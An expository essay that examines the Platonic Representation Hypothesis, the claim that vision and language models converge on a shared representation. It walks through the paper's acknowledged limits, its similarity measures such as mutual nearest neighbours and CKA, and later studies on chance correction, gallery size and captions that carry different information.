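# The limits that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis paper acknowledges

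## The hypothesis and the limits its authors state

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a conjecture about neural networks, the systems behind modern image recognition and chatbots. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it in May 2024 and published it that July as a position paper. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are "converging to a ...". If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should come to represent the world in much the same way.

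The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects outside cast on a wall. In the hypothesis, photographs, sentences and sounds are the shadows, and the real world casts them. Isola, the senior author, summarized the argument in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) by saying that language models and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

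### Comparing two models

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that it uses in later computation. This vector is the network's representation of the input, written f(x) for an input x. The kind of data a network takes in, such as images, text, audio or video, is its modality. Two networks' representations can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and the twelfth entry in one has no natural counterpart in the other.

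Huh and colleagues therefore compare similarities. For any two inputs, they take the inner product of the two vectors, K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩, by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For vectors of a given size, the total is largest when they point in the same direction. The table of these values for every pair of inputs is the model's kernel. Rotating all of a model's vectors together changes their entries but not the kernel, so two models can have quite different vectors and still, by this definition, represent their inputs identically.

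On the project page that accompanies the paper, Huh and colleagues illustrate the idea with fruit. A language model assigns some similarity to the words "apple" and "orange", and a vision model assigns some similarity to pictures of the two fruits. If those two values roughly match, and the values for other pairs do too, the models are aligned. A lorry should be far from both fruits in both models. The test needs paired data, typically pictures with captions, so that each similarity in one model can be compared with its counterpart in the other.

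Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree and does not refer to whether an AI system shares human values. Convergence is the further claim that alignment rises as models become larger and more capable. In the fruit example, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" says that the meaning of "apple" is only "roughly" the same in the two modalities, because a colour photograph shows whether the fruit is red or green, which the word doesn't specify.

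### Two claims in one sentence

The hypothesis combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The convergence claim is that models are becoming alike. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues had already described an end point where all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way. They called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The reality claim is that what the successful networks share is a statistical model of the world behind the data. Huh and colleagues state explicitly that their hypothesis needs both claims.

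The convergence claim could be true without the reality claim. Two models trained on the same photographs might become similar because both learned the quirks of that collection. Agreement between models with different training sets is better evidence, and agreement between a vision model and a language model is better still, which is why the argument relies so heavily on the paper's comparison of the two on captioned Wikipedia pictures. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, raise the possibility that the common structure comes from the human, earthbound conditions under which all such data are produced.

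Ramidi and Scharp split the hypothesis into five theses: that a common structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is growing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first, reject the last, and leave the other three open. One of their examples is the word "dragon", which is near "serpent" and "monster" in English and near the equivalent words in Portuguese, even though dragons do not exist.

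They object to a somewhat stronger notion of reality than the one Huh and colleagues defined. The paper defines "reality" as the joint probability distribution over the events that generate the data, and it allows an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. A defender could answer the dragon example by counting stories and paintings of dragons as events with their own statistics. I think that reply works only if "reality" shrinks towards the patterns in what people write and draw. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the same step, from observed convergence to a single underlying reality.

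Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence:

- The more tasks a model has to perform well, the fewer representations will serve for all of them.
- A larger model can express a wider range of functions, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one.
- Deep networks lean towards simple fits to the data, and the authors expect this lean to strengthen with size, so that large models settle on similar solutions out of the many that would fit.

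These causes mainly concern the convergence claim. For the reality claim, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adds that a model of the world would be useful for any task grounded in the world. It also argues mathematically that, in an idealised setting, certain networks end up with a kernel that depends only on the underlying events.

### The six limits

Huh and colleagues discuss six objections in Section 6 of the paper, "Counterexamples and limitations". The objections apply to different steps of the argument, and some are much more serious than others.

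Three of the limits concern the evidence for convergence. The experiments rely mainly on the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the share of an input's closest neighbours that two models have in common. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges an active debate about the merits of this and every rival measure. Second, alignment between language and vision models rises but reaches only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. Third, the same convergence has not yet been seen in some domains, such as robotics, which has no standard way of representing the state of the world and whose slow, expensive hardware limits the supply of data. The authors expect other modalities to follow vision and language, but that is a forecast. The upward trend they observed still stands, but it shows only that models are becoming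 more alike, which falls well short of showing that they share a representation.

The proposed causes may not apply to special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and a narrow job may allow shortcuts, or even effective representations "detached from reality". Huh and colleagues state that their argument holds only for systems optimised to perform well on many tasks. This is a restriction of scope more than a counterexample, but the headline sentence does not include it.

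Sociological bias is another possible cause of convergence. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and they favour designs that run well on the computers they have. If models resemble one another because their makers share aims and equipment, the models may still be converging, but their convergence is not evidence that they are coming to represent reality. Better measurements of alignment would not show which cause is responsible, because alignment would rise under either explanation.

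The remaining objection is that different modalities may contain different information, so their representations may not converge to the same end point. The authors ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", a counterexample they credit to the paper's anonymous reviewers. They concede that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation, and that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for bijective observations, which record the world without losing or adding anything. This is the only one of the six limits for which they say the hypothesis itself needs a new version.

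### Reservations elsewhere in the paper

Some of the qualifications appear outside Section 6. The paper's opening figure shows a scene of coloured shapes that a camera records and a sentence describes, and the accompanying text mentions touch as another way to observe the same scene. The authors raise the objection about missing information in a footnote on the second page, well before they present the evidence. They note that touch could convey the shapes but not the colours, and call this "an important limitation to our hypothesis".

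Before the mathematics, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" presents its account as "just one concrete candidate" for the form of the shared representation, since other modelling assumptions could lead to other candidates. The general hypothesis could therefore be true even if this candidate is wrong, and a proof about the candidate does not prove the general hypothesis.

The third reservation concerns hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. If models are approaching an accurate picture of reality, and scale is what moves them toward it, hallucinations should become rarer as models grow. Huh and colleagues make this depend on future training data being "a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements", and they add that this may not happen. They also expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less, though the biases would remain.

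### The headline and the "more nuanced version"

The headline sentence states without conditions that neural networks in general are converging, and it says what they are converging to. In Section 6, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* says that "a more nuanced version" of the hypothesis "will need to be developed" for observations that are not bijective and for abstract concepts. As a starting point, it suggests that models will converge to the same representation when their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, the representation with less information will align with the richer one only up to a cap, which depends on how much information the two inputs share and on the capacity of each model. The paper adds that this cap "might or might not be practically important".

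If alignment between language and vision models stopped rising at a low level, that would count against the headline hypothesis but be compatible with the nuanced version, in which a plateau may simply be the cap. The nuanced version therefore predicts little until someone can estimate the cap independently. LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, has since proved a conditional result for one family of networks, which learn by predicting the representation of one view from another. When each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, such networks trained separately on different modalities reach the same representation up to a rotation. Otherwise, their misalignment is bounded. This is the sort of result called for in Section 6, though it covers only one way of training.

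Wider discussion of the hypothesis often leaves out these conditions. In *Understanding the nuances of human-like intelligence*, a profile by his department, MIT EECS, Isola said that models trained on language, images and sound "should converge on that world model in the end". Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, went further and drew consequences for AI safety, intellectual property and the demand for computer chips. Trask was responding to *Plato’s Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that a rotation and a single change of scale let one language model use another's internal representation of a fact. This is good evidence that language models share some structure, but "validated" is too strong for the hypothesis as a whole, because the finding involves no images and doesn't show whether the models represent reality or the text they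 all learned from.

### Isola, Efros and a weaker hypothesis

Isola defends the hypothesis partly by appealing to the purpose of science. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he told Quanta Magazine in January 2026. He said researchers could study how models differ, but that this "somehow has less explanatory power" than identifying what they have in common. He therefore gives more weight to cases in which models converge than to cases in which they may not. He acknowledges that the issue is far from settled, and he was content that half the community called the idea obvious and the other half called it obviously wrong.

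Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, told the magazine, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about." He thinks the differences between models reveal more than the similarities. He objects that the pictures and captions in the Wikipedia data contained very similar information by design, whereas most of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium to another, which is why they visit an art museum "instead of just reading the catalog".

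This is the paper's own objection about missing information, weighted differently. Isola's preference for universals does not answer it, because what he prefers to study has no bearing on how much two modalities share. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026), Efros and his co-authors take up the question that Section 6 left open. They credit Huh and colleagues with anticipating the cap and argue from their own measurements that it matters in practice. In their view, image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the finer detail differently, each within its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it.

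Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a weaker hypothesis between these positions, that networks converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". This means that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances or the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. They reason that models with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbourhoods, but the same neighbourhoods can occur in different geometries. The Platonic hypothesis therefore predicts this local agreement, but finding it cannot establish the Platonic hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues also caution that similarity has no ground-truth scale, so they report whether evidence for convergence is present and do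 not claim to prove it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "local". It finds that agreement on which inputs are related extends to the links that connect the whole data set, while agreement on exact distances falls away.

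## How similarity between models is measured, and what a score of 0.16 means

### The image-text experiment

The score of 0.16 comes from an experiment on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Huh and colleagues gave each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns by matching images to text.

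Each layer of a network produces its own vector for an input. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also had to turn each caption into a single vector. They got a clear result when they averaged the vectors for all the words, but found no strong alignment when they used only the last word's vector. The published score for two models is therefore the score of their best-matching pair of layers, which may be well above the score of a typical pair.

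The mutual nearest-neighbour score works as follows. For each picture, list the k other pictures that the vision model places closest to it. For its caption, list the k other captions that the language model places closest. Then count the items that appear on both lists and divide by k:

score(i) = |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The final figure is the average over all 1,024 items, with k = 10. (An appendix table describes the measure as intersection over union, which would divide by the number of different items on the two lists together and give a lower figure. The paper's formula divides by k.)

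A score of 0.16 means that the two lists of ten share 1.6 items on average. If the models had nothing in common, each item on one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of appearing on the other, and the score would be about 0.01, so the observed score is about sixteen times what chance would produce. The score also rises roughly linearly with how well the language model predicts web text, which is the main evidence for convergence between images and text.

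Huh and colleagues do not say how much of the remaining gap is noise, but a score of 1 is a harsh standard, because even two vision models given the same pictures do not reach it. Koepke and colleagues measured overlaps of 0.48 to 0.68 between pairs of vision models on a similarly sparse set of photographs. By that standard, 0.16 is roughly a quarter to a third of what one could reasonably expect.

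Some of the gap looks like noise. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) compared how language models and text-embedding models represent common English words. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, as expected if each model estimates a word's position from a limited number of examples. Subtracting each model's average vector also raised agreement. But the comparison used only text, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between images and text has the same cause.

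### Why the neighbour score replaced CKA

Huh and colleagues first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure that compares two kernels in full. It first centres each kernel, so that an entry is positive when two inputs are more alike than usual and negative when they are less alike. It then multiplies the matching entries of the two kernels, adds up the products and rescales the total:

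CKA(K, L) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The result is 1 when the centred kernels are proportional to each other. With 1,024 inputs there are more than half a million pairs, and most pairs consist of two inputs that have little to do with each other. The neighbour score ignores nearly all of these unrelated pairs.

CKA showed only a "very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. Huh and colleagues dropped it, arguing that it is too strict for their purpose because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They also built a hybrid that applies the CKA calculation only to pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models. When k covers the whole set, the hybrid is ordinary CKA. As they lowered k, alignment rose more clearly with language ability.

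However, a measure that skips distant pairs tests a weaker claim than the paper makes. The paper defines a representation by its whole kernel and argues mathematically that whole kernels coincide, including for distant pairs such as oranges and Bill Gates. The authors also chose this measure after CKA gave disappointing results, and they report that the image-text results depend on the measure and on the task that the vision model learned. These limits don't make the trend false, but it is established only for near neighbours until another measure confirms it.

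### Correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues asked whether larger models might score higher for reasons that have nothing to do with what they represent. They identified two.

Width, the number of entries in a model's vectors, can inflate CKA scores. Some of the language models use 8,192 entries, eight times the number of inputs in the test. When random vectors have far more entries than there are inputs, they point in nearly unrelated directions, so each input resembles only itself. Every kernel then approaches the same table, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and two kernels match even if the models share nothing. Gröger and colleagues prove for a simple random model that, with the number of inputs fixed, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours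 and n inputs, doesn't depend on width.

The other is depth. Two models with 12 and 32 layers have 384 layer pairs, and a researcher who reports the highest of 384 scores tends to get a higher number than one who reports the highest of 50, even when all the scores are due to chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, then rerun the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After several hundred shuffles, they find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They set any score at or below that threshold to 0, keep a perfect score at 1, and rescale the values in between.

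They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. For each measure they calculated the correlation between the language model's ability and its alignment with vision:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
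| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The neighbour trend barely changes after the correction, which supports the original experiment. The CKA trend mostly disappears, though 0.45 is still some way from zero. All 204 pairs still score above chance on CKA, so image and text models do share some of their overall layout. The correction makes it doubtful whether larger models share more of it.

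Gröger and colleagues present the uncorrected rise in CKA as a reproduction of the earlier evidence, but their correlation of 0.86 is much stronger than the "very weak trend" that led Huh and colleagues to abandon CKA. The correction therefore removes a trend that the original paper did not rely on.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that chance explains the effect of width. They argue that real representations are far from random and that extra dimensions let a model keep its concepts further apart, so wider models might really be more alike. They found that the models' raw vectors, unlike random ones, do not become closer to perpendicular as width increases. However, the shuffling procedure does not depend on vectors behaving like random ones. When Gröger and colleagues ran it on real vision models with the number of images fixed, the chance threshold rose with width.

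A more damaging objection is that searching over layers can make the correction subtract too much from the models whose chance level grows fastest. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA varies between layers, depending on how many directions a layer effectively uses. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the real match occurs. In the LLaMA family, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction, while in the Pythia family it only fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

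When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, although two of the families had only three model sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Their results also point to a weakness in the neighbour score. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large values before scaling each vector to length 1. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the neighbour score rose with model size with the cap (a correlation of 0.84) and fell without it (−0.92).

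### A larger gallery

Correcting for chance does not change the size of the test. Each model looks for neighbours within a set of inputs called the gallery, and 1,024 varied Wikipedia items make a sparse one. Suppose the gallery contains only two cars. A vision model and a language model will probably both pick the second car as the nearest neighbour of the first, because nothing else is closer. In a gallery of millions, the two models may sensibly pick different neighbours. The vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model may find a caption about the same make of car.

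Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the gallery while keeping the original 1,024 items as queries. For DINOv2 and the smallest OpenLLaMA model, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million. In the larger gallery, the two lists of ten have about one item in common for every twelve queries. The score also fell for larger models and for models from other families.

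A score could fall this way simply because the test gets harder, so the comparison with same-modality pairs is the important part of the experiment. As the gallery grew, scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 for two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes, for two DINOv2 models, and for DINOv2 paired with CLIP's image encoder. These pairs lost at most half their overlap, while the image-text score for the single nearest neighbour shrank about fiftyfold over the same range.

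The chance level falls even faster than the score, so 0.008 is still more than ten thousand times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that this ratio is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail. An overlap of about 1% therefore indicates partial agreement, however unlikely it would be by chance.

When k was set to 1% of the gallery size (k = n/100), the score stayed stable from a thousand items to millions. In a gallery of one million, stronger language models no longer aligned clearly better with vision at k = 10, but they did at k = n/100.

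### Newer language models

The convergence claim should also hold for models that did not exist in May 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, 19 from the original study and 36 more recent. They fitted a straight line to the original 19, relating benchmark performance to alignment with DINOv2, and checked how well it predicted the rest. They report the fit as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative when the line does worse than guessing the newer models' average.

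The trend partly continued on two benchmarks close to ordinary text prediction, with an R² of 0.30 on HellaSwag (commonsense sentence completion) and 0.49 on Wikitext. It did not continue on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. Newer models that beat the best of the original set did not align better with vision.

Even the partial success disappeared when the researchers separated models with only basic training from those with further tuning. R² was then negative for each group on all six benchmarks. R² was also negative throughout when they replaced the neighbour score with corrected CKA or with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairwise distances in each model and correlates the two rankings.

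The test has weaknesses. The vision models were held fixed, which could itself have limited alignment, although the plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2. The straight line is also a questionable forecast for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, because Huh and colleagues had described a sudden rise there rather than a linear relationship. The results from the 55 models still show that a language model can become much better at reasoning without moving closer to DINOv2, which counts against a simple reading in which any gain in capability brings convergence.

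### Local, coarse or structural

Gröger and colleagues describe their result as local agreement on "who is near whom". Koepke and colleagues object to the word "local" because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of a very mixed collection, and items that close may share little more than a broad category. They think the "local" agreement that remains after correction and the "global" agreement that fades both reflect the same coarse overlap.

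The rise in alignment with model size flattened when Gröger and colleagues widened the neighbourhood to about the nearest tenth of the data, and disappeared when Koepke and colleagues narrowed it to the nearest hundred-thousandth. The rise therefore shows up most clearly around the nearest hundredth, the scale used in the original experiment. Both "local" and "coarse" can describe that scale, though it is not fine detail, so the results agree better than the labels suggest.

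Shi and colleagues show that the neighbour score depends on the ratio of k to the size of the gallery, so enlarging the gallery at a fixed k measures similarity at a finer scale. They attribute the collapse at least partly to this change of scale. On captioned photographs, each tenfold increase in the gallery left about 27% of the image-text score, compared with 62% for pairs of vision models and 98% for language models that differed only in their random starting point. The change of scale explains why scores fall, but not why image-text scores fall so much faster, and on that point the conclusion of Koepke and colleagues still holds.

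You et al., who also dispute the word "local", published their test in September 2026. They connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links (a minimum spanning tree) and count the links that two models share. After correction, this overlap also rises with model size. They then require the two models to agree on the length of each shared link or the distance to each shared neighbour. At a strict setting, only 5 to 6% of the original agreement remains.

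That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because a steep fall was bound to happen. At the strict setting, a 1% mismatch between two distances reduces a link's weight by about 63%. The more telling result is that the rise with model size also weakens as the requirement tightens.

The evidence from spanning trees is weaker. These trees always link each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found in October that such links make up about 88% of those that image and text models share. Tree overlap therefore measures mostly the same thing as the neighbour score at k = 1, which would explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between their tree measure and the neighbour score. The remaining links, which join clusters, agree more often than chance, but this agreement has not been shown to increase with model size.

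Shi and colleagues rank all these measures by strength. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, ranks at the top because it requires models to agree on every distance, while the neighbour score ranks near the bottom.

Shi and colleagues tested whether image and text models put distances in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. Across 136 pairs, such stretching accounted for almost none of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues reach a similar result with photographs and long captions. Image-text pairs reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, which mainly reflects a few dominant directions of variation, but only 51 to 58% on RSA, which reflects the full ordering of distances.

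Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap between models is noise. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA between image and text was 0.75, and adding all the finer structure lowered it to 0.55. If the finer structure were noise, adding it should also have lowered the agreement between two vision models or two language models, but that agreement fell by 0.02 or less. Much of the gap between image and text models is therefore detail that models of one modality reproduce reliably and models of the other arrange differently.

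## Information that images and text do not share

Huh and colleagues give two examples of information that only one modality carries. Language cannot fully convey what it is like to see an eclipse, and a picture cannot fully convey a sentence about free speech. Each modality therefore carries some information that the other lacks, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption in the mathematical part of the paper that every modality captures the world perfectly.

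### From co-occurrence to a common kernel

The argument starts from an idealised world, a sequence of separate events that follow an unknown probability distribution. A camera or a writer provides only recordings of these events, which Huh and colleagues call observations.

Some observations tend to occur close together in time. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a pair taken from the same short stretch of time consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be how often each occurs overall. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

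PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

It is zero when a and b occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, positive when more often, and negative when less often.

The networks in the argument are contrastive learners, which learn by telling real pairs from random ones. During training, such a network receives some pairs of observations that occurred close together and others that have nothing to do with each other. It has to judge which is which from the inner product of the two vectors. The best possible judge gives the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real, and by Bayes' rule this equals the PMI plus a constant:

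⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + c

A network that reaches this optimum therefore has a kernel equal to the PMI table, apart from the constant. Vectors with exactly these inner products do not always exist. Huh and colleagues prove that such vectors exist when the world is smooth enough, under a condition they admit is "somewhat strict".

To extend this result from one modality to others, the argument assumes that observations are bijective, so that in each modality every event has exactly one recording and every recording comes from exactly one event. Replacing events with their recordings then changes the labels but not the probabilities. Two photographs have the same PMI as the two events they record, and so do the two matching sentences. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same kernel, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

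Huh and colleagues checked the idea on colours. They counted which pixel colours lie within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and turned the counts into PMI. They also took the vectors that two language models give to sentences containing 20 colour words. Both methods recovered roughly the layout of colours in human perception. It is an encouraging result, though colour words are a favourable case, because language has names for the very distinctions under test. (Whether such statistics describe the world or only the data is a separate dispute.)

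### When a description leaves something out

An invented example illustrates what happens without bijection. Suppose the world has four equally likely events: a red apple, a green apple, a red car and a green car. Things of the same colour tend to occur together. Each ordered pair of the same colour, including an event paired with itself, has probability 3/32, and each ordered pair of different colours has probability 1/32. If the events were independent, every pair would have probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

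Colour photographs are bijective here because each of the four events looks different from the others. For two events of the same colour, the PMI is log₂(3/32 ÷ 1/16) = log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. For two events of different colours, it is log₂(1/32 ÷ 1/16) = −1 bit.

Now suppose that each caption is only "apple" or "car". Each caption covers two events and has probability 1/2. The probability of getting "apple" twice is the sum over the four pairs of apples, 3/32 + 1/32 + 1/32 + 3/32 = 1/4, which equals the 1/2 × 1/2 expected if the captions were independent. The probability is also 1/4 for "apple" with "car" and for "car" with "car", so the PMI between captions is zero for every pair.

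| Pair of events | PMI between photographs (bits) | PMI between captions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple and red car | 0.58 | 0 |
| Red apple and green apple | −1 | 0 |
| Red apple and green car | −1 | 0 |

If captions never mentioned colour, a text model would learn none of the colour structure, however large it was and however many captions it was trained on. Captions that included colour, such as "red apple", would restore the agreement between the text and image models.

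The amount of shared information can also be a poor guide to alignment. A photograph in this world carries two bits, enough to tell four events apart, and the caption conveys one of those bits. The two inputs share half of the photograph's information, but their kernels have no structure in common because all of the structure was in the bit that the caption leaves out.

### The cap and the first test of it

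Huh and colleagues' fallback is that a "lower-information" representation can approach a richer one only up to a cap set by shared information and model capacity. This wording fits a picture with a terse caption better than it fits their own two examples taken together, where each modality contains information the other lacks. The cap is also only an upper limit, and two models may stay well below it, as the apples and cars show.

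"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cites CLIP as a reason to think that the cap may not matter in practice. CLIP's training rewards it only for capturing what an image and its caption have in common, yet it does very well on many purely visual tasks. This is good evidence that the shared information is useful, but weaker evidence of how much information is shared. Many vision tests ask for categories that people have names for, which is the kind of information captions contain, so a model could pass them and still represent everything else in its own way.

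Huh and colleagues also ran what they call a preliminary test. They had a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, summarise very detailed descriptions of photographs at several lengths. Alignment between language and vision models rose as the summaries became longer. A cap on alignment set by shared information would produce this result, but longer summaries also give the language models being compared more words to average over.

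### Varying what the modalities have in common

To control the overlap directly, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, built artificial data. Each example had two inputs, which contained a shared block of numbers and a private block each. The researchers trained a separate network on each input to predict a label, then compared the networks' representations with CKA. The label depended on a fixed count of the numbers, and the researchers varied how many of those came from the private blocks. The highest alignment that any pair of networks reached fell as the label depended on more private numbers.

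The two inputs contained the same shared numbers throughout, but the numbers worth keeping changed with the task. The limit in this experiment therefore came from the task as well as the inputs, whereas the nuanced version of the hypothesis mentions only the information in the inputs and the capacity of the models.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also scrambled the second input with a function that loses no information, and heavier scrambling still lowered alignment. Deeper networks could largely restore it when the label depended on numbers that both inputs shared, but extra depth did not reliably help when the label depended on numbers present in only one input.

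The test on real data is weaker. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues took the Wikipedia pictures and captions from the original experiment, deleted some of the characters in the captions and replaced some of the pixels with noise. Alignment with DINOv2 fell as the damage increased. But this damage removes shared information without adding meaningful information that only the images or only the text contain. It also gives the models inputs unlike anything they were trained on, which could lower the scores by itself.

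They also tested whether better-aligned networks perform better. For images of digits paired with recordings of spoken digits, where both inputs carry the same fact, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.94 for vision and 0.97 for audio. Across four datasets about emotion, humour and sarcasm, the correlation ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, followed up by forcing networks to align during training and varying how strongly they did so. The best strength depended on how much task-relevant information the two modalities shared.

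### More frames and more captions

If poor inputs lower the score, richer ones should raise it. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this with video in *Dynamic Reflections*. They used 1,024 clips of about ten seconds, each captioned by ten people, and applied the same neighbour score as the original study.

With one frame and one caption, DINOv2 and the best language model outside Google's Gemma family scored 0.18, close to the original 0.16. With more frames and all ten captions, the best pairs scored close to 0.4. Using ten captions instead of one raised the score by 60% on average. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scores in earlier work were low largely because the test data was too limited.

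They fitted the results with a formula in which the score approaches a ceiling S as the number of frames (n_f) and captions (n_c) grows:

score = S − (C_f × n_f^(−α) + C_c × n_c^(−β))

The two subtracted terms are penalties for having too few frames and too few captions. For DINOv2, with one of each, the penalties are 0.05 for frames and 0.13 for captions, so the shortage of captions lowered the score more. The formula fits very closely, and it predicts that unlimited frames and captions of this kind would raise the score to only 0.37 for DINOv2 and 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a network trained on video without any text. Both scores are lower than the overlap between two vision models, although that overlap was measured on different data. Koepke and colleagues found that the higher video scores drop when the gallery grows from 1,000 clips to 100,000, a weakness they share with the image scores.

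One result suggests that information is not the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues took a second set of videos, each with one long caption, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, rewrite each caption as ten short ones. The short captions aligned better with the videos than the original captions did, even though the originals were their only source.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the order of events, using simple animations in which one coloured shape appears before or after another. For a caption of the form "red appears after green", the closest neighbour in the language models was "green appears after red", which has the same words but the opposite meaning. The caption with the same meaning, "green appears before red", was further away. The order was in the text, but the layers chosen for the comparison arranged captions mainly by their words.

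### Longer captions

Koepke and colleagues ran a much larger version of the caption-density test. They had a newer Gemini model describe photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, at lengths from one short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. For reference, they used the agreement between two vision models given the same photographs, which they call the vision ceiling.

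Longer captions increased image-text agreement at first, as Huh and colleagues had found, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, agreement had reached most of the vision ceiling on CKA but only a little over half of it on RSA. Agreement between language models was high at every caption length, so the plateau was not simply due to the models failing to process long captions.

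The result for the original 1,024 Wikipedia pictures is more favourable to the hypothesis. The Wikipedia captions aligned worse with the pictures than even the shortest generated captions did. Language models also agreed less on the Wikipedia captions, with an RSA of 0.75 for two models from different families, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on generated captions. The Wikipedia captions therefore caused some of the gap in the 2024 experiment. With generated captions, RSA between images and text rose from 0.48 to 0.64 as the text grew longer, then levelled off.

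### Several captions for one picture

Real data also breaks the one-to-one rule because one picture can have many correct captions and one caption can fit many pictures. In the English Wikipedia data, Koepke and colleagues found that about a quarter of the images had more than one caption.

To test the effect, they used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. The neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per photograph. The same decline appeared with naturally occurring duplicates from Wikipedia.

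Much of this fall comes from the measure itself. Once a prompt has 12 images, the closest neighbours of any one of them tend to be the other 11. The text side has only one copy of the prompt, so its neighbours must be different prompts. The lists therefore stop matching even if neither model has changed how it arranges the data. Koepke and colleagues checked this with CKA and RSA, which do not depend on short lists of neighbours. As images were added, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59, and both were just as steady when captions were added. Their abstract lists the decline among the evidence against convergence, while their appendix treats it, more accurately, as a property of the score. The test shows that the neighbour score is unsuitable for such data, but it provides little evidence about whether images and text share a representation.

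### The reply from Isola's group

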